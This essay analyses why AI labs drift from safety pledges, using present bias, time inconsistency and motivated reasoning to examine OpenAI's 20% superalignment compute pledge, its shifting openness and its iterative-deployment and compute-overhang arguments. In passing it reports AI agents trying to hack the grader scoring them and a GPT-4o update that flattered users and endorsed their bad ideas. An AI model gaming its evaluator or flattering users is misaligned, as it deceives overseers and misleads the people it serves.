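Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the coming years and can reconsider at any time. Even if everything turns out as expected, that person generally won't stick to the plan unless they discount the future at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Strotz supposed that most people are instead born giving extra weight to the near future.

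Later economists, including Laibson, who credits Strotz with the first formal theory of commitment, expressed this extra weight in a short formula for present bias:

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is a benefit or cost that arrives now, u₁ is one that arrives in a year, and so on. The factor δ discounts future benefits and costs at a constant rate. The factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, shrinks all future benefits and costs by the same extra proportion.

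Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a pledge will cost a lab 6 when it falls due and return 10 a year later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so present bias is the only discounting. Well in advance, both the cost and the return lie in the future, so the lab halves both and values the pledge at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = +2. On the due date, the lab counts the cost in full but still halves the return, so the value falls to −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

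The lab therefore makes the pledge sincerely but later wants to drop it, even though it has learned nothing new. Without present bias, the pledge would be worth +4 on both dates. With a β of 0.5 and a cost of 6, any return between 6 and 12 makes the pledge look worthwhile in advance but not when it is due.

Strotz described two strategies for people who see this coming. They can precommit, either by removing the later choice, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or by attaching a penalty to it. In the example, any penalty above 1 would be enough. Or they can plan consistently, rejecting every plan they know they won't follow and choosing the best of the rest, which for a lab would mean promising less.

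It is unclear how well present bias describes a company, which has directors and finance staff whose job is to compare costs across years. But a lab that divides up its chips every quarter may still, when a launch is near, give the next few months far more weight than its leaders would have given those same months two years earlier.

### Promises that have already done their work

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan can fail in this way without any present bias. The policymaker in the paper has fixed goals and considers the whole future, but the plan can still fail because other people act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

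One of their examples is a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there does best to announce that it will never build dams and levees. But once people have built houses on the plain, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it.

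A pledge to put safety first can help a lab hire researchers and win the trust of donors and officials. Once those people have given their work, money or support, the lab has part of what it wanted from the pledge but still has to make the sacrifices the pledge requires. If it will need to recruit again, it has a reason to keep its word, because people who have seen it break one promise will give less in return for the next. That reason weakens as the lab becomes able to use valuable shares and large computers to attract people instead.

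People trust a promise less from the start if they expect whoever made it to change their mind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to sell shares, reports that traders on a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing at roughly one in three when its pause commitment was new, and at about 2% by June 2026. The early figure is hard to interpret because some traders may have expected Anthropic to finish its safeguards in time and so never need to pause.

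### Costs that outgrow the penalty

A promise can also become too expensive for a lab to keep even if the lab's preferences never change. Suppose keeping a promise costs a lab $10 million a year at first, and this cost triples every year. Breaking the promise would cost a fixed $1 billion in lost staff, customers and reputation. After t years, the annual cost of keeping it is $10 million × 3ᵗ, which passes $1 billion when 3ᵗ = 100, or after about 4.2 years.

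A larger fixed penalty delays this point surprisingly little. What matters more is whether the penalty grows too:

| Penalty for breaking the promise | Years until the annual cost exceeds it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, fixed | 4.2 |
| $2 billion, fixed | 4.8 |
| $10 billion, fixed | 6.3 |
| $1 billion, doubling every year | 11.4 |
| $1 billion, tripling every year | Never |

Some evidence suggests that the penalties for weakening a safety policy have not kept up with the stakes. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that investors seem to have ignored the lower scores, since they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026.

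The timing of a failure to keep a promise can help distinguish rising costs from present bias. A present-biased lab hesitates as soon as the promise falls due, even if the cost is what it expected, while a lab with rising costs keeps the promise until the cost gets too high. If the second lab had forecast that the cost would triple every year, it also knew roughly when it would want to stop, which makes an open-ended promise harder to defend.

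### People who inherit a promise

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest living brother controls the income from an estate, and one brother dies each year. Each new head weighs the brothers' interests differently and may undo what the last one arranged. A company's successive leaders really are different people. They have to give something up to keep a promise that somebody else made, and they may get little credit for keeping it.

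In a fast-growing lab, many employees joined after it made its early promises. OpenAI had about 100 employees in 2019 and 770 in November 2023, so even if nobody had left, at most 13% of its 2023 staff could have been there when it created the capped-profit company. Fortune (2024) observed in May that newer employees often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had come from AI research or safety communities. Departures changed the mix further. A former researcher told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by that August.

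Staff turnover explains a weakened promise better when the person who left had been defending it. New staff do not necessarily care less about safety, and junior employees rarely decide whether a company keeps its promises.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* that it had no solution and promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on finding one.

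*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

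The exact amount of compute OpenAI owed is hard to determine. One source told Kahn that the company never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The company's later figures give a rough idea of what each reading would have required. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

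| Reading of the pledge | Capacity needed in the first three years | Share of 2024 capacity | Share of 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 0.04 GW | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% in each year | 0.01 GW | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1–2% a year, then the rest | 0.002–0.004 GW | 0.3–0.7% | 0.1–0.2% |

The table assumes that the compute OpenAI had "secured" was the capacity it was running in 2023. If "secured" also covered chips on order, OpenAI owed more. But newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year once these improvements are counted, so the shares of its actual computing would be smaller than the table shows.

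OpenAI had promised safety a share of the compute it already had, so the amount was fixed while the company grew. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* attributes the failure to rising costs, arguing that OpenAI could have given about 20% of its compute to safety for most of its existence but could no longer do so as its capital needs and competition grew. That would be a good explanation only if the promise had covered 20% of all future compute.

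Friar's revenue figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI earned about $10 billion in annualised revenue per gigawatt it ran in 2023, 2024 and 2025. By this crude measure, even on the most demanding reading in the table, the pledge would have tied up capacity worth $400 million in each of those years. That was a fifth of OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and about a fiftieth in 2025. The true cost could have been higher, because the last few chips may be worth more than the average in a shortage. But the pledge was already failing in its first year, so years of compounding costs can't have been the cause.

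Present bias fits better, because giving up chips would have slowed OpenAI's other work immediately, while the benefit of controlling superintelligence lay years away. The long deadline and the lack of a yearly minimum also made the pledge easy to postpone. Strotz noticed that people who resolve to be frugal usually plan to start later. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so it can still argue that it has time. At its 2025 capacity, it could meet the whole pledge by devoting all its computers to the problem for about 8 days if the pledge is read as 5%, or 31 days if it is read as 20% in each year.

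The same facts would fit leaders who had valued products more all along, or a lab that expected no serious penalty. Without an agreed way to measure the 20%, outsiders could hardly prove that OpenAI had fallen short.

Turnover probably made the shortage worse. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Five of them said access to chips got worse after that. Another said the problems had existed from the start, which suggests that Sutskever's absence was not the original cause. Altman and Brockman were running OpenAI both when it made the pledge and when the team closed.

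In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour its 20% compute commitment (US Senate, 2024). The company replied that it would, and Altman explained that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). This is partly consistent with the original announcement, which said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it has reinterpreted the pledge as one that is much easier to meet.

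OpenAI may also have had good reasons to reorganise the work. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman argued for rigorously testing models under development and putting less emphasis on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in moving the researchers into the company's wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Neither argument explains why OpenAI refused the team's requests while the team still existed. The most likely explanation is that executives put the pledge off each quarter because little would happen if they did, and that after November 2023 nobody on the team had the standing to stop them.

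### Which pledges failed and which survived

If promises erode because they require large sacrifices under conditions that seemed distant when they were made, we would expect labs to abandon those promises and keep the ones that require little. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and Anthropic's pause commitment both fit this pattern. Keeping either promise could have meant losing the lead in AI, and each lab dropped or weakened its promise without ever having carried it out. The labs have kept their broad statements of purpose, which require little sacrifice because each lab has wide freedom to decide what benefiting humanity involves.

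The order of events fits less well. OpenAI's promise to encourage publication weakened in 2018, before any other promise in the table of pledges, although keeping it cost little money. Publishing may have become a greater competitive disadvantage as OpenAI's results improved and rivals could make more use of them, but OpenAI cited safety and security as its reasons for the change. The promise to stop competing survived for eight years. A promise with a distant condition places no burden on a lab until that condition comes near, so it should often outlast less burdensome promises that labs have to keep every day.

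Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to explain, because it was immediately expensive. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions in 2026 revenue were at risk. The essay argues that customers can reward a refusal they can see, but can't reward restraint in training because those decisions are hidden from them.

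If so, the penalty for giving in would have grown with Anthropic's business, as in the lower rows of the table of penalties. This is plausible, because many companies chose Anthropic as a supplier they could trust. But its valuation rose that spring for several reasons, including very fast revenue growth, and it is hard to tell how much the refusal contributed.

Some commitments became stronger as the stakes rose. In April 2026, directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board for the first time, although a vacancy had ended that majority by October. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September when the model fell short of the company's alignment standards.

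Mowshowitz argued on his blog TheZvi that labs had invested so little in alignment that it was hurting their profits. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and it can do more damage as it becomes more capable. Keeping a promise to test and monitor models can therefore become more profitable as they improve, but a promise to stop building them becomes more expensive to keep.

### The price of binding oneself

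If labs know they will be tempted to break their commitments, they could bind themselves more tightly. Strotz thought people rarely do this because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. A binding rule is harmful if it turns out to be wrong.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the lab still gives up 6 to keep its pledge, but gains 10 only if the rule behind the pledge is right and nothing if it is mistaken. If p is the chance that the rule is right, a lab that binds itself gains 10p − 6 on average, ignoring present bias. Binding is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 0.6.

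At p = 0.7, binding is worth 1. A lab with perfect self-control would do better by staying free if it learned before the due date whether the rule was right. It would then keep the pledge only if the rule was right, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The present-biased lab in the example would break the pledge either way and get nothing, so it should bind itself if it is at least fairly confident in the rule.

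Labs have had good reasons to doubt their early rules. When OpenAI made the 20% pledge, it also said it expected its research priorities to change substantially. A binding duty to use the pledged compute for superalignment over four years could have wasted some of it if other safety research had proved more useful.

Rules can allow for some of this uncertainty. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that always requires the same action, such as never giving flood relief, from one that sets out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. Safety frameworks mostly try to be the second kind, for example by including competitor clauses. But a lab that decides for itself when an exception applies is likely to find one whenever keeping the promise becomes painful, so a more reliable rule would leave that decision to someone with less to lose.

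Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that changes to economic policy might take effect only after two years. Two years is probably too long for AI, because the compute used to train frontier models grows about 25-fold in that time, and a rule could be badly out of date before a lab was free to correct it.

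A much shorter delay would still stop a lab from rewriting a rule to suit a model it is about to release. With a one-month delay, Anthropic could not have narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard or hold the model back another three weeks.

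## How to tell a change of belief from a rationalization

Sometimes a lab drops a promise because it has learned that the promise was a mistake. This is hard to distinguish from giving in to temptation, because new evidence and new interests often arrive together. When a lab trains a much more capable model, it learns that the model could do more harm if misused, which is a reason to keep the details secret. It also has a more valuable product, which is another reason for secrecy. Its leaders may not know which reason led to their decision, and a reversal that benefits the company can still be sincere and correct.

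### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person's wishes push their thinking towards a particular conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposed that these wishes affect which beliefs people recall, how they combine them and how strictly they judge evidence. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. A lab with a good argument for its reversal may therefore still be rationalizing.

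In an earlier experiment, Kunda had students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy and light coffee drinkers reacted alike. In 1992, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found a similar pattern among coffee drinkers.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment in 1995 in which pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same evidence and guessed how much a real judge had awarded, up to $100,000, with a bonus for accuracy. When they knew their side before reading, the students playing the injured motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than their opponents, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading,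 the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Having a stake apparently biased the students mostly while they were reading the evidence.

Expertise does not reliably prevent rationalization. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* cites research in which expert scientists at least sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

### Five tests

These experiments suggest ways to test whether a lab has really changed its mind. Passing such a test counts in the lab's favour only if a rationalizing lab would have been less likely to pass.

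1. Did someone record the new belief before it became profitable? The students who read the evidence before they had a side were less biased, and the same should be true of a lab's leaders.
2. Did identifiable evidence prompt the change? The lab should be able to name a result that it had not expected, and preferably one that could have come out the other way.
3. Do the lab's beliefs also change in costly directions? If evidence were equally likely to help or hurt its interests, five independent changes would all help only one time in 32, or about 3%.
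4. Did disinterested experts change their minds too? They play the part of the men in the caffeine experiment, who read the same article with nothing at stake.
5. Does the lab accept the new belief's inconvenient implications? A lab that thinks its methods are too dangerous to publish, for example, should welcome some other way for outsiders to check its work.

OpenAI's retreat from openness is a good case for these tests because the company changed direction more than once and left a long record of its reasons.

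| Date | What OpenAI did | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Promised to encourage publication and share any patents | Building value for everyone rather than shareholders |
| February 2019 | Withheld the full GPT-2 model, its data and its training code | Misuse, such as fake news and spam |
| November 2019 | Released the full GPT-2 model | No strong evidence of misuse, and help for research on detecting AI text |
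| June 2020 | Offered GPT-3 only through an online service | Revenue, the cost of running the model, and control over misuse |
| March 2023 | Withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training methods | Competition and safety |
| August 2025 | Released the weights of two models called gpt-oss | Wider access, new research and demand from developers |

### A belief on record since 2016

One of OpenAI's founders wrote down the safety argument for secrecy three weeks after the company announced its founding, in correspondence that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Hassabis told Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and sent him a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

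On 2 January 2016, Sutskever explained to Musk that the essay's concern was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

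The email is good evidence that Sutskever sincerely held the safety argument, since OpenAI had no product to protect at the time. It is much weaker evidence that the promise of openness was sincere, because Sutskever added that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted the email in its 2024 reply to Musk, it ended the quotation just before those words, although it attached the original emails.

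OpenAI also gave the public some warning. Early on, when it had 60 full-time staff, it wrote on its mission page that it expected to develop formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. But it also promised not to keep information private for private benefit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI again gave safety and security as its reasons for publishing less in the future.

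OpenAI broke with this position when it released GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for withholding nearly everything about how it had built the model. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models became more capable. By his own account, the danger he had described in 2016 was not yet the main reason for secrecy.

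Sutskever gave The Verge a different impression in the same week. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Boucher, *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*). He may have been speaking for the company, but he had expected this change for seven years. OpenAI passes the first test on safety but fails it on competition, which it had once ruled out as a reason for secrecy.

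### The evidence behind each change

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 does better on the second test. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

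The results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. A medium-sized version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72, and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But after nine months, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so it released the full version.

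For GPT-4, OpenAI gave no comparable evidence that publishing the model's size or training methods would cause harm. Its tests had found dangerous behaviour, but that is a better reason to withhold the weights, which would let users remove the safeguards, than to withhold the parameter count. Details of the training methods could have helped others build a similar model, so OpenAI did have a safety argument, though a much less specific one than for GPT-2.

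OpenAI again did a serious test before it released gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could. They gave it web access and tasks related to creating biological threats, and had it practise on hacking challenges. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk.

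This study could have given OpenAI a reason not to release the model, and Altman did postpone the release in July 2025 for more safety tests. But OpenAI had announced its plan to release an open model months earlier, and had itself set the risk level the model needed to stay below. The study is better evidence that the release was reasonably safe than that safety evidence changed OpenAI's mind.

### Changes that cost OpenAI something

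OpenAI's views on openness have mostly followed its interests. Openness helped it recruit when it had nothing to sell, but once it had a valuable product, it benefited from secrecy. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's free model had alarmed investors, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In a statement that spring, reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had learned from conversations with startups and developers that they needed models they could customise and run themselves.

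OpenAI did give something up by releasing gpt-oss. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman described the models as "the result of billions of dollars of research". According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a model OpenAI was selling. But OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later and kept its weights private. OpenAI had given up even less by releasing the full GPT-2 in 2019, because other developers had already released larger models.

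The original decision to withhold GPT-2 is harder to explain by profit. OpenAI had no product based on the model, and many researchers mocked the company for exaggerating the danger, though the controversy also brought OpenAI a lot of attention. Overall, OpenAI does poorly on the third test, but its interests don't explain everything.

### What outsiders thought

Experts outside the labs never shifted as a group towards secrecy. In 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* made a case for releasing the model but didn't claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against release. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, some critics argued that secrecy would make it harder to develop safeguards, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

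Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. This has not happened. On 24 July 2026, 77 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

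Most of the signatories were companies with something to gain, so their agreement doesn't satisfy the fourth test. Academics are more independent, but they need open models for their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has warned that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share copies that no one can monitor. Experts still disagree, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI was following expert opinion in 2023 or 2025.

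### The inconvenient implications

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab, so a lab that withholds details for safety should accept some other form of scrutiny. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI committed to independent auditing and said it planned to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these third parties or promise to follow their advice.

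In July 2026, OpenAI signed a letter saying that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", according to PPC Land. If OpenAI fully believed this, it would have a strong reason to release the weights of its best models, but it still keeps them private. It could reasonably answer that openness is good for some models and too dangerous for others. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but had not explained how broad access would work within it.

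Anthropic did not sign the letter and was more willing to accept a rule that would also apply to itself. Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including closed ones, and opposed a ban on open weights partly because a ban would protect American labs from competition. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic argued that tests should establish whether broad access favours attackers or defenders. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so his position could also benefit Anthropic.

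The practical effect of secrecy has also changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous model's weights private may delay misuse by only a few months, unless other developers also hold back. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software or prepare for a biological threat.

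OpenAI's leaders probably believed the safety argument for secrecy, but competition led them to apply it sooner and more broadly than the argument required. Sutskever hardly rationalized the decision to keep details of GPT-4 secret, since he told a reporter that competition was the main reason. The greater risk of rationalization came later, when OpenAI defended its secrecy by quoting an email about a danger that had played a smaller part in the decision.

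### The belief that a nonprofit could pay

OpenAI's founders concluded from their 2017 compute estimates that donations could not pay for AGI, and later costs proved them right. When they reached this conclusion, they did not yet have a company whose shares could make them rich. Musk agreed with them, and that September he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, according to OpenAI. But he had a personal interest, because he wanted to own most of it.

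The founders had some financial interest in this belief from the beginning. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit while the people building it received startup-like pay. By late 2017, Brockman was writing privately about making billions.

The belief does well on the first two tests, but it doesn't justify everything OpenAI later did. It implies that a lab aiming at AGI needs investors, but not that those investors need unlimited returns. OpenAI accepted this in 2019 when it capped what they could earn. To justify removing the caps in 2025, OpenAI also had to believe that a cap no longer made sense in a market with many AGI projects. It came to believe this while negotiating with investors who wanted the caps gone, so this second change of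 belief deserves more suspicion than the first.

### How incentives produce sincere beliefs

A person can pass every test of sincerity and still have their job at a lab because they hold a convenient belief. Suppose half of all qualified researchers think it is acceptable to build frontier AI and half have serious doubts. If 80% of the first group would accept a job at a frontier lab, but only 20% of the doubters would, then 80% of the lab's recruits will think its work is acceptable. Suppose also that each year 10% of the recruits who approve of the work leave, compared with 30% of the doubters. After three years without new hiring, about 89% of the remaining staff will approve of the work, although nobody has changed their mind or lied.

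Anthropic's founding and early hiring selected for people who were unusually worried about AI but willing to help build it. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to treat AI as one of the most neglected dangers. People who thought that nobody should build AI had little reason to apply.

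Departures can narrow the range of opinion further. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day the company listed its shares, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. He may have more influence on the public now, but Anthropic lost one of the people most likely to object in its meetings.

A change of personnel can also look like a change of belief. Sutskever, who had said that open-sourcing AI was unwise, left OpenAI in May 2024. When Altman said eight months later that the company had been wrong to be so closed, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. The company's position could have changed between 2023 and 2025 because different people were deciding, without anyone changing their mind.

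In daily work, arguing for a model's release can be more rewarding than arguing for a delay. An engineer who finds a good reason to release lets colleagues finish a project, while a reason to wait gives them more work. Staff can notice this even if managers don't punish dissent. People who regularly argue for release may also get more projects to run, and so more say in the next decision.

Selection weakens the first test in particular. Karnofsky favoured escape clauses before he joined Anthropic, so he did not invent the view to suit his employer. But a lab can put someone in charge of a policy because that person already holds the view the lab needs. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the managers making the choice find people with that view more sensible.

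A belief produced by incentives can still be true. Frontier labs hired many people who believed that larger models trained with more compute would be much more capable, and those people were right. Outsiders therefore have to examine the argument as well as the motives of the people making it.

Critics of the labs are also a selected group. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". They may be right, but the researchers Adler knows, like Anthropic's employees, are not a random sample of experts.

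## The reasons labs give for departing from their pledges

Neither the labs nor their critics are neutral, so it helps to examine their arguments apart from their motives. OpenAI has mainly argued that releasing models early helps society adapt to AI. Anthropic has argued that it must work at the frontier to do useful safety research and influence other companies. Nearly every lab also argues that if it stopped, someone worse would build AI. People can check parts of each argument, and a lab that takes its own argument seriously should be able to name an observation that would make it stop.

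### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models to the public so that developers and society learn from each step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because people would have time to try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI also wanted to avoid situations in which developers had only "one shot to get it right".

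OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to see withholding the model as "outsized caution", which it blamed on an old view of AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. He is probably right, since OpenAI studied the effects of each version before releasing the next. A lab that treats waiting as part of its method can stop between steps, but it will be less willing to do so if it remembers waiting as a mistake.

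There is good evidence that real use reveals problems that testing misses. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had worried about people using GPT-3 for disinformation, but had also found them using it for spam about dubious medical products and for racist role-play. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had done well in formal tests, although some testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

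However, a lab can learn such things without hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI at first offered GPT-3 only to people who applied for access. Labs also discovered some of the most alarming failures of 2026 without a public launch. Amodei says that in the August incident, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, which suggests they were being tested rather than working for a customer. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it.

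Each release also gives rivals and investors a reason to hurry. ChatGPT prompted Google's "code red", and a commenter in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's essay, argued that it had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder. OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up the race. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce the effect. This concern was one reason OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, but it still launched GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

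OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, for example if deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. It set no threshold for that judgment and named nobody to make it. By September 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki, believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

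Some of his colleagues had reached similar conclusions by July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the view at OpenAI that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. This view follows from the same premise as the 2023 essay, that gradual change is safer, but in 2023 OpenAI used that premise to justify releasing models early.

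### The spare-compute argument

OpenAI also argued that delay could be dangerous. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest to build AGI soon, provided it then improved slowly. One reason was that starting early would leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning less accumulated computing power that developers had not yet used.

Suppose the supply of AI chips triples every year. If labs use the new chips as they arrive, each year's largest training run is three times the size of the previous year's. If the labs stop for four years while chipmakers continue, the first run afterwards could be 81 times as large as the last one before the stop. Society would then face the whole increase at once instead of in four yearly steps.

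This argument depends on several assumptions. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines one of them, that there is little spare compute now compared with later. The essay also notes that other safety gains could matter more, even if a slow transition is safer and an early start makes one more likely. It therefore adds the assumption that extra time is worth more once AI starts improving rapidly than before.

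The assumption about how much spare compute existed looks doubtful in hindsight. OpenAI's computing capacity grew nearly tenfold between 2023 and 2025, so an AGI built in 2023 would have had plenty of room to expand quickly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had objected to Altman's essay because developers could still greatly increase the compute they used.

OpenAI's plans for more hardware weaken the argument further. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Another commenter asked why anyone worried about spare compute would want to do this. OpenAI could answer that none of its chips sit idle because it uses them as they arrive, but that use would help cause the rapid progress that it wants society to adjust to gradually.

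Labs' orders also pay for much of the growth in AI hardware. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had committed about $900 billion to compute. If a lab stopped ordering chips when it stopped training, less spare compute would build up. A lab that relies on the spare-compute argument should therefore change its mind if chip production turns out to depend heavily on its own orders, but that dependence is hard to test while orders keep rising.

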